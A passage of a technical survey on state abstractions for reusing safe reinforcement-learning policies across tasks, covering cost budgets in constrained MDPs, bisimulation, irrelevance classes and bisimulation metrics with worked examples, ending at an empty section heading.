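# State abstractions for transferring safe policies between reinforcement learning tasks with different observations

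## The problem: reusing a safe policy when the new task shows more

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The result is a policy, a rule that chooses an action for each situation. Some errors are unacceptable in a machine that moves among people, so engineers often train it first in a laboratory or a simulator, where a collision harms nobody, and then transfer the policy to the place where the machine will work. Reusing the policy becomes difficult when the new setting provides information that the training setting did not.

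Suppose a small robot learns in the laboratory to move around a flat floor without entering dangerous areas. It has no set destination there, but at work it has to reach a goal, and an extra sensor reports where the goal is. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, using Safety Gym, a simulator that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The robot gets lidar readings instead of map coordinates. These are rings of numbers that show how near objects are in each direction, with a separate ring for each kind of object. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, which documents a later version of the same tasks, lists 16 numbers each for the goal, the hazards and the fragile vases, 48 in all. Without the goal ring there are 32, and a neural network built for 32 inputs has no weights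 for the other 16, so the old policy cannot accept the new reading.

Knight and Achiam (2020), in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, described "safe transfer" as learning a general policy in a low-stakes environment and moving it to a more complex, high-stakes one while still satisfying the safety constraints. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) uses the same arrangement for driving. A teacher policy learns basic driving in a simpler task that lacks the target task's rewards, then guides a new learner in the target task.

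### Rewards, costs and a budget

The usual model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and γ makes later rewards count for less. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s.

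A toy case with four states (start, hazard, detour and exit) illustrates this with numbers. From the start, the robot can take a short or a long route. The short route reaches the exit in one step with probability 0.7 and slides into the hazard with probability 0.3. From the hazard, each step reaches the exit with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the robot in the hazard. The long route always leads to the detour, and the next step from there reaches the exit. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

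The discounted return of an action is the reward that the agent can expect to collect from then on:

Q^r(s, a) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_t | s_0 = s, a_0 = a ]

Here E is the expected value, r_t is the reward at step t, and the agent follows π after its first action. Going long delivers the 10 one step late, so its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the robot goes short, its return h from inside the hazard satisfies h = 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × h, which gives h = 9.09. The return from the start is then 7 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 9.09 = 9.45. On reward alone, the robot should go short despite the risk of entering the hazard.

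A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a second signal, the cost c(s, a), and a limit d on its expected total. The cost-return has the same form as the return:

Q^c(s, a) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c_t | s_0 = s, a_0 = a ]

By default, Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to each step with an unsafe interaction and 0 to every other step. Under this rule, the cost-return from inside the hazard in the toy case is 1 / (1 − 0.45) = 1.82. Going short from the start has a cost-return of 0.9 × 0.3 × 1.82 = 0.49, and going long has a cost-return of 0. The agent must now maximise E[Σ_t γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ_t γ^t c_t] ≤ d, where d is the safety budget. A policy is safe if its expected cost-return is at most d.

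| Policy at the start | Return | Cost-return | Chance of ever entering the hazard | Expected steps in the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 9.45 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Toss a coin | 9.23 | 0.245 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Always long | 9.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The short route is safe with a budget of 0.5 but not with a budget of 0.25. With the smaller budget, tossing a coin to choose between the two routes is safe and performs nearly as well as the best safe policy.

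The formula limits the cost-return from the start of a run, averaged over the possible starting states. If the robot is already inside the hazard, its cost-return is 1.82 whatever it does next, which exceeds both budgets. So "safe" can mean safe from the usual start or safe from every state, and the second is much more demanding. The transfer theorem that Yang and colleagues later build on these definitions uses the second meaning.

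Instead of using a second signal, one could subtract a penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. Ray and colleagues advise against this because one can't tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The toy case supports their advice, since the best policy is always short with any penalty below about 0.93 and always long with any penalty above it. The coin toss never beats both, though it is nearly the right answer for a budget of 0.25. Ray and colleagues also conjecture, without testing it, that costs should transfer between tasks better than rewards do. For example, a rule against striking people applies to a robot whatever it is building, but a reward for assembling one product gives little information about how to assemble another.

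### What the budget allows

A limit on expected total cost is weaker than what most people mean by "safe". Ray and colleagues mention another definition, in which a person labels each state safe or unsafe and the agent is safe only if it never enters an unsafe state. In the toy case, only the long way meets that definition, while the budget of 0.5 allows a policy that ends up in the hazard in three runs out of ten. Averages can also hide rare disasters. A budget of 5 unsafe steps per run allows a policy that avoids every hazard in 99 runs out of 100 and spends 500 steps in a hazard in the other run.

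Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven ways of writing the constraint. Some limit an expected value, as above. Stricter ones require the total to stay within budget with probability 1, or require the same of the cost at every single step. The survey also connects the expected total to the chance of ever going wrong. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality), and therefore

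P(ever unsafe) ≤ Σ_t P(unsafe at step t) = E[number of unsafe steps].

For the short way, the inequality is 0.3 ≤ 0.6. A small enough budget on the undiscounted count therefore limits the chance of any accident, and a budget of zero amounts to a ban, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if they (almost) never occur. But a budget of 1 or more puts no limit on that chance. Yang and colleagues use budgets of 5, 8 and 25 in their three test layouts, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Budgets this large are compatible with touching a hazard in every episode. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint covers the episode as a whole and allows a few unsafe actions along the way.

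Discounting loosens the constraint further. With γ = 0.99, the value in those experiments, an unsafe step at time 500 adds less than 0.01 to the total. A robot that spent all 1,000 steps in a hazard would have a discounted cost of only about 100, so a discounted budget of 25 is generous. Ray and colleagues don't discount costs in their own experiments, so there a budget of 25 means an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Comparing budgets across papers therefore requires checking whether each one limits the discounted or the undiscounted sum.

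With a suitable choice of cost, a limit on the expected total also limits the probability of entering an unsafe state. To keep that probability at or below δ over steps 0 to T, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to an unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to a safe state, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this allows at most δ unsafe steps on average, so by Boole's inequality the probability of any unsafe step is also at most δ. With γ below 1, the probability can exceed δ by an amount of order δT(1−γ). This is negligible for short runs and γ near 1, but at 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99 the factor T(1−γ) is about 10. A tighter constant restores the guarantee, but at those settings it shrinks the permitted discounted total by a factor of about 2,300. Even without discounting, a policy can meet the probability limit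 and still exceed the same limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. The short way, for example, meets a 30% limit on the chance of entering the hazard, but its 0.6 expected unsafe steps would break a limit of 0.3 on the count.

A guarantee about expected total cost therefore carries over only the old policy's average cost. If the robot occasionally hit a hazard in the laboratory, it will still do so after a perfect transfer.

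### Removing the extra input

The laboratory is the source task, where the safe policy is trained, and the workplace is the target task, where someone wants to reuse it. In Yang and colleagues' setup, the source task provides costs but none of the target task's rewards. Unsafe steps do no harm in the source task, so the policy can make mistakes while it learns, but in the target task mistakes can do harm from the first step.

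Write what the robot receives in the target task as [x_c, x_r]. The safety part x_c holds everything the laboratory also supplied, including the hazard readings. The task part x_r holds the goal readings. The remedy for the mismatch is a function that throws the second part away:

φ([x_c, x_r]) = x_c

Such a function is a state abstraction. It maps detailed states to coarser ones, and in doing so merges all the states that differ only in what it discards. The source policy can now run in the target task by applying φ first, which gives the lifted policy:

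π_lifted(a | s) = π_source(a | φ(s))

(The paper's prose describes the map as going from source states to target states. Its formula has the direction above, which is the one that works, since each laboratory state corresponds to many target states.)

For example, suppose each ring has only two readings, one for the left and one for the right. The hazard ring reads (0.8, 0.0), meaning a hazard is close by on the left, and the goal ring reads (0.0, 0.6), meaning a goal is on the right. The function φ keeps only the hazard readings, (0.8, 0.0). If the source policy turns right with probability 0.9 on those readings, so does the lifted policy, and it would do the same if the goal were on the left.

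Running, staying safe and doing the new job are separate requirements for the lifted policy, though they are easily confused. Running is the easiest to meet, because φ gives the input the right size and the only other condition is that both tasks share the same actions, which Yang and colleagues assume outright. This assumption rules out some transfers. Safety Gym's simplest robot has two actuators and its four-legged robot has twelve joint controls, so mapping the inputs alone would not let a policy for one control the other.

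Safety is the hard part of transfer, and most of the theory concerns it. The lifted policy chooses actions the same way it did in the laboratory, but the resulting costs depend on the target task. The transfer theorem guarantees that the policy stays within budget if φ merges only states with equal cost-returns and the target's budget is no smaller than the source's.

The lifted policy usually fails at the new job. Suppose the robot starts on a clear stretch of floor with the same x_c in every run, but the goal is on its left in half of the runs and on its right in the other half. The lifted policy goes left with the same probability p in both cases, so its first move is correct half of the time whatever p is. A policy that reads x_r can make the correct move every time. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which calls lifted policies "derived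 policies", makes the general point that once an abstraction merges two states, no policy built on it can treat them differently, so the best policy for the detailed task may be ruled out.

Two things keep the robot from heading for the goal under the lifted policy. The source task never rewarded it for reaching anything, and the policy's input does not include the goal. More training could fix the first problem. In the simplest layout that Yang and colleagues test, the hazard and the goal stay in the same place in every episode, so a robot that knew its heading could in principle work out the way to the goal from the hazard readings alone, and training with a reward might teach it to. When the goal moves between episodes, no amount of training on x_c will help. The robot may still reach the goal by chance, but heading for it requires a new policy that takes the full input.

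### States and observations

The discussion so far has treated the lidar readings as states, but strictly speaking they are observations. In an MDP, the current state and action are enough to predict what happens next, so the history adds no further information. An observation is whatever the sensors deliver, and it may leave out information needed for that prediction. Sutton and Barto's lecture *Partial Observability* adds observations to the model explicitly, with a set of possible observations and a function O(a, s, o) for the probability of observing o after action a in state s. Suppose the robot's sensor in the toy case gave the same reading in the hazard and on the detour. The next step would have a cost of 1 in the hazard and 0 on the detour, and the robot could tell which to expect only by remembering its route. Spaan (2012) notes that hiding state features in this way violates a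 key assumption of most reinforcement-learning techniques.

Real readings fall short in the same way. Safety Gym can include moving obstacles, and a single lidar reading gives an obstacle's position but not its direction of travel. The lidar's range is also limited, and Safety-Gymnasium lists a maximum distance of 3. Yang and colleagues follow common practice and treat the vector of readings as the state, so their guarantee holds for the simulated robot only to the extent that the readings are an adequate state.

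The abstraction φ can introduce the same defect. In a warehouse where a forklift starts up whenever the robot comes near the goal, two target states may have identical hazard readings but very different future costs, because one is beside the goal and the other is far from it. The full input [x_c, x_r] distinguishes them but x_c alone does not, so a policy that was safe in the laboratory, where there was no forklift, could exceed its cost budget in the warehouse. On the ordinary Safety Gym floor, the goal has no such effect. When the robot reaches it, the simulator draws a new goal position and leaves the rest of the layout alone, so the hazard readings predict future costs about as well without the goal readings as with them. Telling these situations apart requires a precise test for when two states may be merged. Bisimulation, the earliest exact test, allows merging only if every action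 gives both states the same immediate signal and the same probabilities of reaching each group of merged states.

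## Exact abstraction, 1997 to 2006: bisimulation and the irrelevance classes

The idea of merging states without losing information is older than reinforcement learning. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, traces bisimulation back to lumpability, a property of Markov chains that Kemeny and Snell set out in *Finite Markov Chains* (1960). A Markov chain moves at random between states, with no actions and no rewards. Suppose someone divides its states into groups, or blocks. The chain is lumpable if any two states s and s′ in the same block have the same total probability of moving into each block C:

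Σ_{u∈C} P(u | s) = Σ_{u∈C} P(u | s′)

The sequence of blocks is then also a Markov chain, because knowing the exact state inside a block wouldn't improve any prediction of the next block. The forklift warehouse fails this test if each block groups the states with the same hazard reading, because the chance of meeting the forklift also depends on the distance to the goal.

Larsen and Skou added labels to the steps of such processes and called the resulting equivalence probabilistic bisimulation, according to *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026). Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, applied it to MDPs, and Givan, Dean and Greig developed it further in *Equivalence Notions and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2003). In an MDP, a bisimulation is a division into blocks in which any two states s and s′ of the same block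 meet two conditions for every action a:

r(s, a) = r(s′, a)

P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a) for every block C

Here P(C | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to a state in C. The second condition is lumpability, applied to each action separately. Two merged states may lead to different next states, as long as each action takes them to each block with the same probability.

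### Partition refinement, step by step

Giving every state its own block satisfies both conditions but doesn't reduce the number of states. The useful bisimulation is the coarsest one, which has the fewest blocks. Partition refinement finds it by starting with blocks that are too large and splitting them until both conditions hold.

Suppose a warehouse robot can reach the exit by a left or a right aisle, each two steps long. At the start, its two actions, "left" and "right", determine which aisle it enters. Inside an aisle, either action moves it forward.

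| State | Next state | Reward for either action |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Left 1 or right 1, as chosen | 0 |
| Left 1 | Left 2 | 0 |
| Right 1 | Right 2 | 0 |
| Left 2 | Exit | 10 |
| Right 2 | Exit | 10 |
| Exit | Exit | 0 |

1. Group the states by reward. This gives {left 2, right 2} and {start, left 1, right 1, exit}.
2. Compare the probabilities of moving into {left 2, right 2}. They are 1 from left 1 and right 1, and 0 from the start and the exit. The larger block splits into {left 1, right 1} and {start, exit}.
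3. Compare the probabilities of moving into {left 1, right 1}. They are 1 from the start and 0 from the exit, so these two states separate.
4. Check every block again. Left 1 and right 1 both move into {left 2, right 2} with probability 1, and left 2 and right 2 both move to the exit. Nothing splits, so the procedure stops.

Six states have become four: the start, the first half of an aisle, the second half of an aisle, and the exit. If a step from right 1 succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise left the robot in place, step 2 would also separate left 1 from right 1, but left 2 and right 2 would still share a block.

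No bisimulation of this MDP has fewer blocks, because the procedure never separates states that some bisimulation groups together. Grouping by reward doesn't separate bisimilar states, since they have equal rewards. Suppose bisimilar states are still together after some number of rounds. Each current block is then a union of bisimulation blocks. Bisimilar states have the same probability of reaching each bisimulation block, so they have the same probability of reaching each current block, and the next round won't separate them either.

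Dean and Givan adapted their algorithm from methods for shrinking finite automata. It works on states described by a list of features, without enumerating every combination of features. It can also start from any initial partition of the states. That choice matters for safety because it determines which signal the final blocks preserve, and Dean and Givan's partition preserved the reward.

### The five irrelevance classes

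Bisimulation preserves the whole model of the task, which is more than good decisions require. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted the techniques of the time into five classes by what each one preserves. Write Q^π(s, a) for the return under policy π, and Q\*(s, a) for the return when the agent follows the best policy after action a. An abstraction φ belongs to one of these classes if any two states s₁ and s₂ that it merges meet the condition given:

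- **Model-irrelevance:** r(s₁, a) = r(s₂, a) and P(C | s₁, a) = P(C | s₂, a), for every action a and block C.
- **Q^π-irrelevance:** Q^π(s₁, a) = Q^π(s₂, a) for every action a and every policy π, where π must itself treat merged states alike.
- **Q\*-irrelevance:** Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action a.
- **a\*-irrelevance:** the states in each block share a best action a\*, and Q\*(s₁, a\*) = Q\*(s₂, a\*).
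- **π\*-irrelevance:** the states in each block share a best action.

Model-irrelevance and bisimulation are the same condition. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this formally, showing that a model-irrelevance abstraction maps each state to its block in a bisimulation. The other four classes preserve progressively less: the action values under every policy, the best action values, the best action together with its value, and the best action alone.

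The table uses a made-up example to show how the five classes differ. In it, "end" means that the run stops, γ is 0.9, and the last column gives the strictest class that allows merging that row's state with A.

| State | Action a | Action b | Can merge with A under |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reward 9, end | Reward 0, end | |
| B | Reward 9, end | Reward 0, end | Model-irrelevance |
| C | Reward 0, then a state where both actions give 10 and end | Reward 0, end | Q^π-irrelevance |
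| D | Reward 0, then a state where a gives 10 and b gives 0, and both end | Reward 0, end | Q\*-irrelevance |
| E | Reward 9, end | Reward 5, end | a\*-irrelevance |
| F | Reward 4, end | Reward 1, end | π\*-irrelevance |

In C, action a is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 whatever the robot does next, so it has the same value as in A under every policy, even though its immediate reward differs. In D, a is worth 9 only if the robot then makes the right choice. E has the same best action as A, with the same value, but the other action has a different value. F matches A only in which action is best.

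One abstraction is finer than another if it makes all the same distinctions between states and possibly more. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* notes that this gives only a partial order, since two abstractions may each make distinctions that the other lacks. The five conditions, however, form a single sequence from model-irrelevance (the finest) to π\*-irrelevance (the coarsest), and each condition implies the next.

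The step from model-irrelevance to Q^π-irrelevance follows by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, every state is worth 0. If merged states have equal values V_k(C) with k steps left, then with k + 1 steps left

Q_{k+1}(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_C P(C | s, a) V_k(C)

and everything on the right is the same for merged states. To get from Q^π to Q\*, start with any policy that treats merged states alike and repeatedly switch to the action with the highest value. Merged states have equal values, so they can switch to the same action each time, and this process ends at an optimal policy. Equal Q\* values for every action imply a shared best action with a shared value, and dropping the requirement on the value leaves π\*-irrelevance.

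### Building the abstract model

To plan with merged states, a program needs one reward and one set of transition probabilities for each block. Averaging supplies both. Give each state s a weight w(s) so that the weights in each block x add up to 1, and define

r̄(x, a) = Σ_{s∈x} w(s) r(s, a)

P̄(x′ | x, a) = Σ_{s∈x} w(s) P(x′ | s, a)

The weights may be equal, or they may reflect how often the agent visits each state. Under bisimulation they make no difference, because all states in a block have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each block. Under the other classes the model can change with the weights, which raises the question of whether its best policy is still best in the original task.

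Walsh, Li and Littman restate in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that, for every class except π\*-irrelevance, an optimal policy for the abstract model is also optimal in the original MDP. This is because, if all the states in each block have the same optimal value, the abstract value of an action is Σ_{s∈x} w(s) Q\*(s, a). That average equals the optimal value only if the action is optimal in every state with positive weight.

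The argument fails for π\*-irrelevance because merged states can have different optimal values. Suppose the robot stands at a junction, where action a leads to state A with no reward and action b leads to state F with a reward of 1. The true values are 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for a and 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 for b. If A and F are merged with equal weights, the merged state is worth 6.5, so a appears to be worth 5.85 and b 6.85. A planner would choose b and lose 3.5. The robot still acts correctly once it reaches A or F, but merging them hides that A is the better state to head for.

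Learning from experience gives a slightly different result. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate for each state and action and adjusts it after every step. Walsh and colleagues report that on merged states it converges to an optimal policy for the three finest classes. For a\*-irrelevance, the estimates may never settle unless the robot's behaviour stays fixed during learning, but choosing the action with the highest estimate is still optimal. For example, when A and E are merged, the estimate for action b moves between 0 and 5 depending on which state the robot has visited more, while the estimate for a stays at 9. With π\*-irrelevance, Q-learning can converge to a suboptimal policy.

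### A lossless abstraction that hides a hazard

None of the five definitions includes cost. Suppose broken glass covers the second half of the left aisle, so that a step from left 2 has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0. The glass doesn't change the rewards or transitions, so partition refinement still merges left 2 with right 2. All five classes allow this merge, since bisimulation is the strictest of them. The merge loses no reward, because both aisles have a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, but the left aisle has a cost-return of 0.81 and the right aisle has a cost-return of 0.

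Averaging the costs as well doesn't help. If left 2 has weight w, the merged state has a cost of w, and the abstract model gives both aisles a cost-return of 0.81w. With w = 0.5, that is 0.405. A planner with a safety budget of 0.5 would then accept both aisles, although the left one exceeds the budget. If the budget were 0.25, it would reject both, although the right one has no cost. If the weights come from the visits of a robot that always took the right aisle, w is 0 and the model contains no cost.

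These classes are also too strict for the transfer problem. The map that discards the goal readings merges states whose best actions in the target task differ, which even π\*-irrelevance forbids. A criterion for safe transfer has to allow that merge but keep the glass separate from the clean floor. Replacing the reward with the cost in the first definition does this in both examples. Cost-model irrelevance, introduced in 2021, is based on this replacement.

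The word "safe" already had another meaning in this literature. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a task into subtasks, which can often ignore part of the state. A taxi on its way to collect a passenger, for instance, doesn't need to know the passenger's destination. Dietterich's *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gave five conditions under which his method can ignore parts of the state and still converge. Andre and Russell's *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2002) used "safe state abstraction" to mean one that preserves hierarchical optimality, the best return achievable by any policy consistent with a given partial program. Hengst's *Variable Resolution Hierarchical RL* likewise contrasted safe abstraction with approximations that may give up some of that return. In this sense, merging the glass with the clean floor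 is safe, because the robot loses no reward.

### Using an abstraction in related tasks

Walsh and colleagues wanted to transfer abstractions rather than policies. They argued that values learned in one task often depend on its size and so transfer poorly, but a feature that is irrelevant in that task may also be irrelevant in a larger version. Jong and Stone had already proposed discovering abstractions in easy domains and using them in hard ones, with policy irrelevance as the criterion, which corresponds to the π\* class.

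The General Abstraction Transfer Algorithm (GATA) of Walsh and colleagues extends this to all five classes. It samples several source tasks from a distribution, solves them, and computes an abstraction of each one. It then finds which features each abstraction depends on. (The paper's definition uses the word "relevant" where its formula describes a feature that can be ignored.) GATA keeps every feature that matters in at least one source task, and the agent learns a new policy in the target task using only those features. Solving the source tasks first takes a lot of work, so the method is worthwhile only if many target tasks follow.

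Their example is a grid world with four features: the coordinates X and Y, a colour, and a counter. One action advances the counter and always has a reward of −1, so the counter's value never matters. Another changes the colour, with a penalty that grows with the colour's number. The value of that action depends on the colour, so Q\*-irrelevance keeps the colour along with X and Y. But changing the colour is never the best action, so a\*-irrelevance keeps only X and Y. If the colour and the counter can each take d values, the number of states is proportional to d² in the full task and to d under Q\*-irrelevance, and doesn't depend on d under a\*-irrelevance.

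In the source task the best action depends only on X, so π\*-irrelevance also discards Y. Planning with X alone then produces a suboptimal policy in the target, for the same reason as at the junction between A and F. Walsh and colleagues measure success as the time needed to find an optimal policy from scratch divided by the time needed with the transferred abstraction, so an agent that never finds the optimal policy with the abstraction scores 0.

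The guarantees for GATA match those for a single task, but they also require a large number of source tasks. Walsh and colleagues omit the proofs for lack of space and acknowledge that the selected features may not be enough if there are few source tasks or the target is unusual. A more basic obstacle for the laboratory robot is that GATA assumes the source and target tasks share their features, and it examines the source tasks to decide which features matter. The laboratory has no goal readings, so GATA cannot determine from laboratory tasks, however many there are, whether those readings are relevant to safety. GATA also trains the new policy from scratch in the target task, where mistakes do harm.

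### Conditions weaker than bisimulation

Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, credit Li and colleagues with showing that bisimulation divides states more finely than grouping by Q-values does, and argue that even grouping by Q-values separates too many states. In their example, an agent walks left along an endless chain of positions towards a reward. The value of a step depends on the distance remaining, so grouping by Q-values separates positions at different distances, even though the right move is the same everywhere.

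One relaxation of bisimulation weights each mismatch in rewards or transitions by how often a chosen policy visits the state and takes the action. Two abstract states are then enough for the chain, one for the goal and one for everything else. But the result depends on the policy. If the chosen policy always walks right, away from the reward, the whole task may collapse into a single state. The same weighting would be risky with costs, since a hazard that the training policy rarely visited would receive little weight, even if the policy used later went through it.

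Bisimulation is also restrictive because it compares actions by name. Suppose the robot had to choose "left" to move forward in the left aisle and "right" to move forward in the right aisle. The aisles would be mirror images, but no bisimulation would merge left 1 with right 1. An MDP homomorphism would, because it maps actions as well as states, and the action map can depend on the state. Rosas shows that bisimulation is the special case in which every action keeps its name. Lifting a policy through a homomorphism that renames actions requires translating the policy's actions back, which the lifted policies considered so far don't need.

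*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) further weakens the link between abstract and detailed actions. Its abstract model may include a move from one block to another if some routine of several detailed steps can reproduce the move with about the same probability and in about the same time. The detailed actions don't need to have matching effects in every state of the block. The paper presents both homomorphisms and bisimulation as special cases of this framework. Finding a suitable routine means solving a constrained MDP, but its constraints ensure that the routine reproduces the abstract move and don't represent hazards.

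All five of the original classes also require whatever they preserve to be exactly equal. If the last step of the right aisle gave a reward of 9.99 instead of 10, grouping by reward would separate left 2 from right 2. The next round would separate left 1 from right 1, and the reduced model would have all six states again. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) mainly objects that exact methods can't merge any states in environments where no two situations are exactly alike. A robot that reads distances from a lidar works in such an environment.

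## Approximate abstraction, 2004 to 2016: distances between states and error bounds

A small change in a transition probability breaks exact bisimulation as easily as a small change in reward does. In the warehouse, suppose a step from right 1 succeeds 999 times out of 1,000 and otherwise leaves the robot in place. Right 1 is then no longer bisimilar to left 1, where the step always succeeds. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) objected that a model's probabilities usually come from experiments or estimates, so a slight error can make bisimilar states appear different. For this reason, *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls exact bisimulation generally impractical in continuous state spaces. Mozifian and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation and then ran it on real hardware.

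Dean, Givan and Leach had proposed a remedy in 1997. They put states with nearly equal transition probabilities in the same block, but this gave the reduced model ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. Ferns and colleagues kept ordinary MDPs and measured how far apart two states are.

### The bisimulation metric

The bisimulation metric is a distance d between states that is zero exactly when they are bisimilar. It satisfies

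d(s, s′) = max_a { |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ W(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a); d) }

The first term compares immediate rewards. The second uses the Wasserstein distance W, also called the Kantorovich metric, to compare where the action leads from each state. Ferns and colleagues multiply the reward term by 1 − γ, which keeps every distance at or below 1. The version above omits that factor, so its distances are in the same units as returns. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) also omits it.

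The Wasserstein distance W between two distributions over states is the solution to a transport problem. Turning the first distribution into the second requires moving probability between states, and moving an amount p from u to v adds p × d(u, v) to a total. W is the smallest possible total. Suppose an action leads from s to u with probability 0.7 and to v with probability 0.3, and from s′ to the same states with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The smallest total comes from moving 0.1 from u to v, so W = 0.1 × d(u, v). If u and v are bisimilar, d(u, v) = 0 and so W = 0. A simpler measure, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It equals 0.1 here however similar u and v are.

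The definition is circular, since computing d requires W and computing W requires d. Ferns and colleagues start with d = 0 everywhere and apply the formula repeatedly. Take a robot with a single action that moves between two rooms, A and B. Each step taken in A has a reward of 1, and each step taken in B has a reward of 0. From A the robot stays in A with probability 0.9, and from B it moves to A with probability 0.4. Turning one distribution into the other means moving 0.5 of the probability between the rooms, so with γ = 0.9 each round replaces d(A, B) with

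1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × d(A, B)

The successive values are 1, 1.45, 1.65 and 1.74, and they approach 1.82.

The distance limits how much the optimal returns of two states can differ:

|V\*(s) − V\*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′)

Here V\*(s) is the return from s under the best policy. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. If the inequality holds with n steps left, moving a unit of probability from u to v changes the expected future return by at most d(u, v), so the total change is at most W. With n + 1 steps left, the return of any action differs between s and s′ by at most the difference in reward plus γW, and d(s, s′) is the largest such sum. In the two rooms the returns differ by exactly 1.82, so the bound can't be improved there.

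The bound is often much looser. With the unreliable step in the right aisle, d(left 1, right 1) is 0.017, while the returns are 9 and 8.9991, which differ by only 0.0009. The distance does shrink gradually towards 0 as the step becomes more reliable, which doesn't happen with exact bisimulation. The excess comes from comparing left 2 with right 1, where the robot stays if the step fails. Left 2 gives the reward of 10 now and right 1 gives it one step later, so their returns differ by about 1. But the metric uses the absolute difference at each step, so the differences can't cancel. It adds 10 for the first step and about 9 for the second, which makes about 19.

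Ferns and colleagues merge states by picking a few seed states and grouping each one with the states within a distance ε of it. They average the rewards and transitions of each group, and show that the group's optimal return differs from that of any member by at most 2ε/(1−γ). Tao and colleagues get a bound half as large for a model in which each group has the rewards and transitions of one representative state instead of the average.

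Ferns and colleagues tested their bounds on a grid of 25 cells with γ at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The bounds followed the shape of the true error as ε grew, but loosened as γ increased. A variant based on total variation was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, but at high γ it switched abruptly from merging nothing to merging everything. The full metric requires solving a transport problem for every action and pair of states in every round. Ferns, Castro and colleagues (2006) acknowledge in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* that the Kantorovich metric takes a lot of computation.

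### Copying actions from the nearest state

The same formula can compare states from two different MDPs if both MDPs have the same actions. Castro and Precup (2010), in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, used such distances to transfer a policy from a small task to a large one. Their algorithms compute a policy for the small task, then use the distances to choose which of its actions to transfer to each state of the large task. The simplest rule takes the best action from the nearest state in the small task.

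The value bound limits how much value this rule can lose. If a target state's nearest source state is at distance δ, the optimal value of each action differs by at most δ between the two states. The copied action may be worth δ less in the target than in the source, and the best target action may be worth δ more, so copying loses at most 2δ. If the robot copies an action at every step, the total loss is at most 2δ/(1−γ), where δ is now the largest distance from any target state to its nearest source state.

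Castro and Precup report that bisimulation metrics are inherently pessimistic, and that variants designed to correct this led to better action transfer. Transfer also worked better when it included temporally extended actions, which are routines lasting several steps, than with single-step actions alone. *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, 2008) presents a variant of the metric that can match actions with different names, so mirror-image aisles may have a distance of zero. Its bound on values is tighter than that of the original metric. Rosas uses the same kind of matching to split the error in estimated values into two parts, one from incomplete learning in the merged model and one from the merging itself. He proposes refining the abstraction once the learning error falls to the size of the merging error.

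Tao and colleagues criticise Castro and Precup's guarantee because it covers only the source task's optimal policy and reflects the effect of a single action. Their own theorem covers any policy π and any map φ from target states to source states, so it applies directly to lifted policies:

max loss in target ≤ [2/(1−γ)] × max_s d(φ(s), s) + [(1+γ)/(1−γ)] × max loss in source

"Loss" here means how much lower the policy's return is than that of the best policy for the same task. On random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, this bound held in every trial, while an earlier empirical measure of similarity between MDPs sometimes fell below the true loss.

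With γ = 0.99, the two multipliers are 200 and 199. A source policy that is 0.1 short of optimal therefore adds 19.9 to the bound, even if the two tasks are identical. The theorem has a more basic limitation for the laboratory robot, because it bounds lost reward and the laboratory task has no target rewards.

### Merging states with similar values

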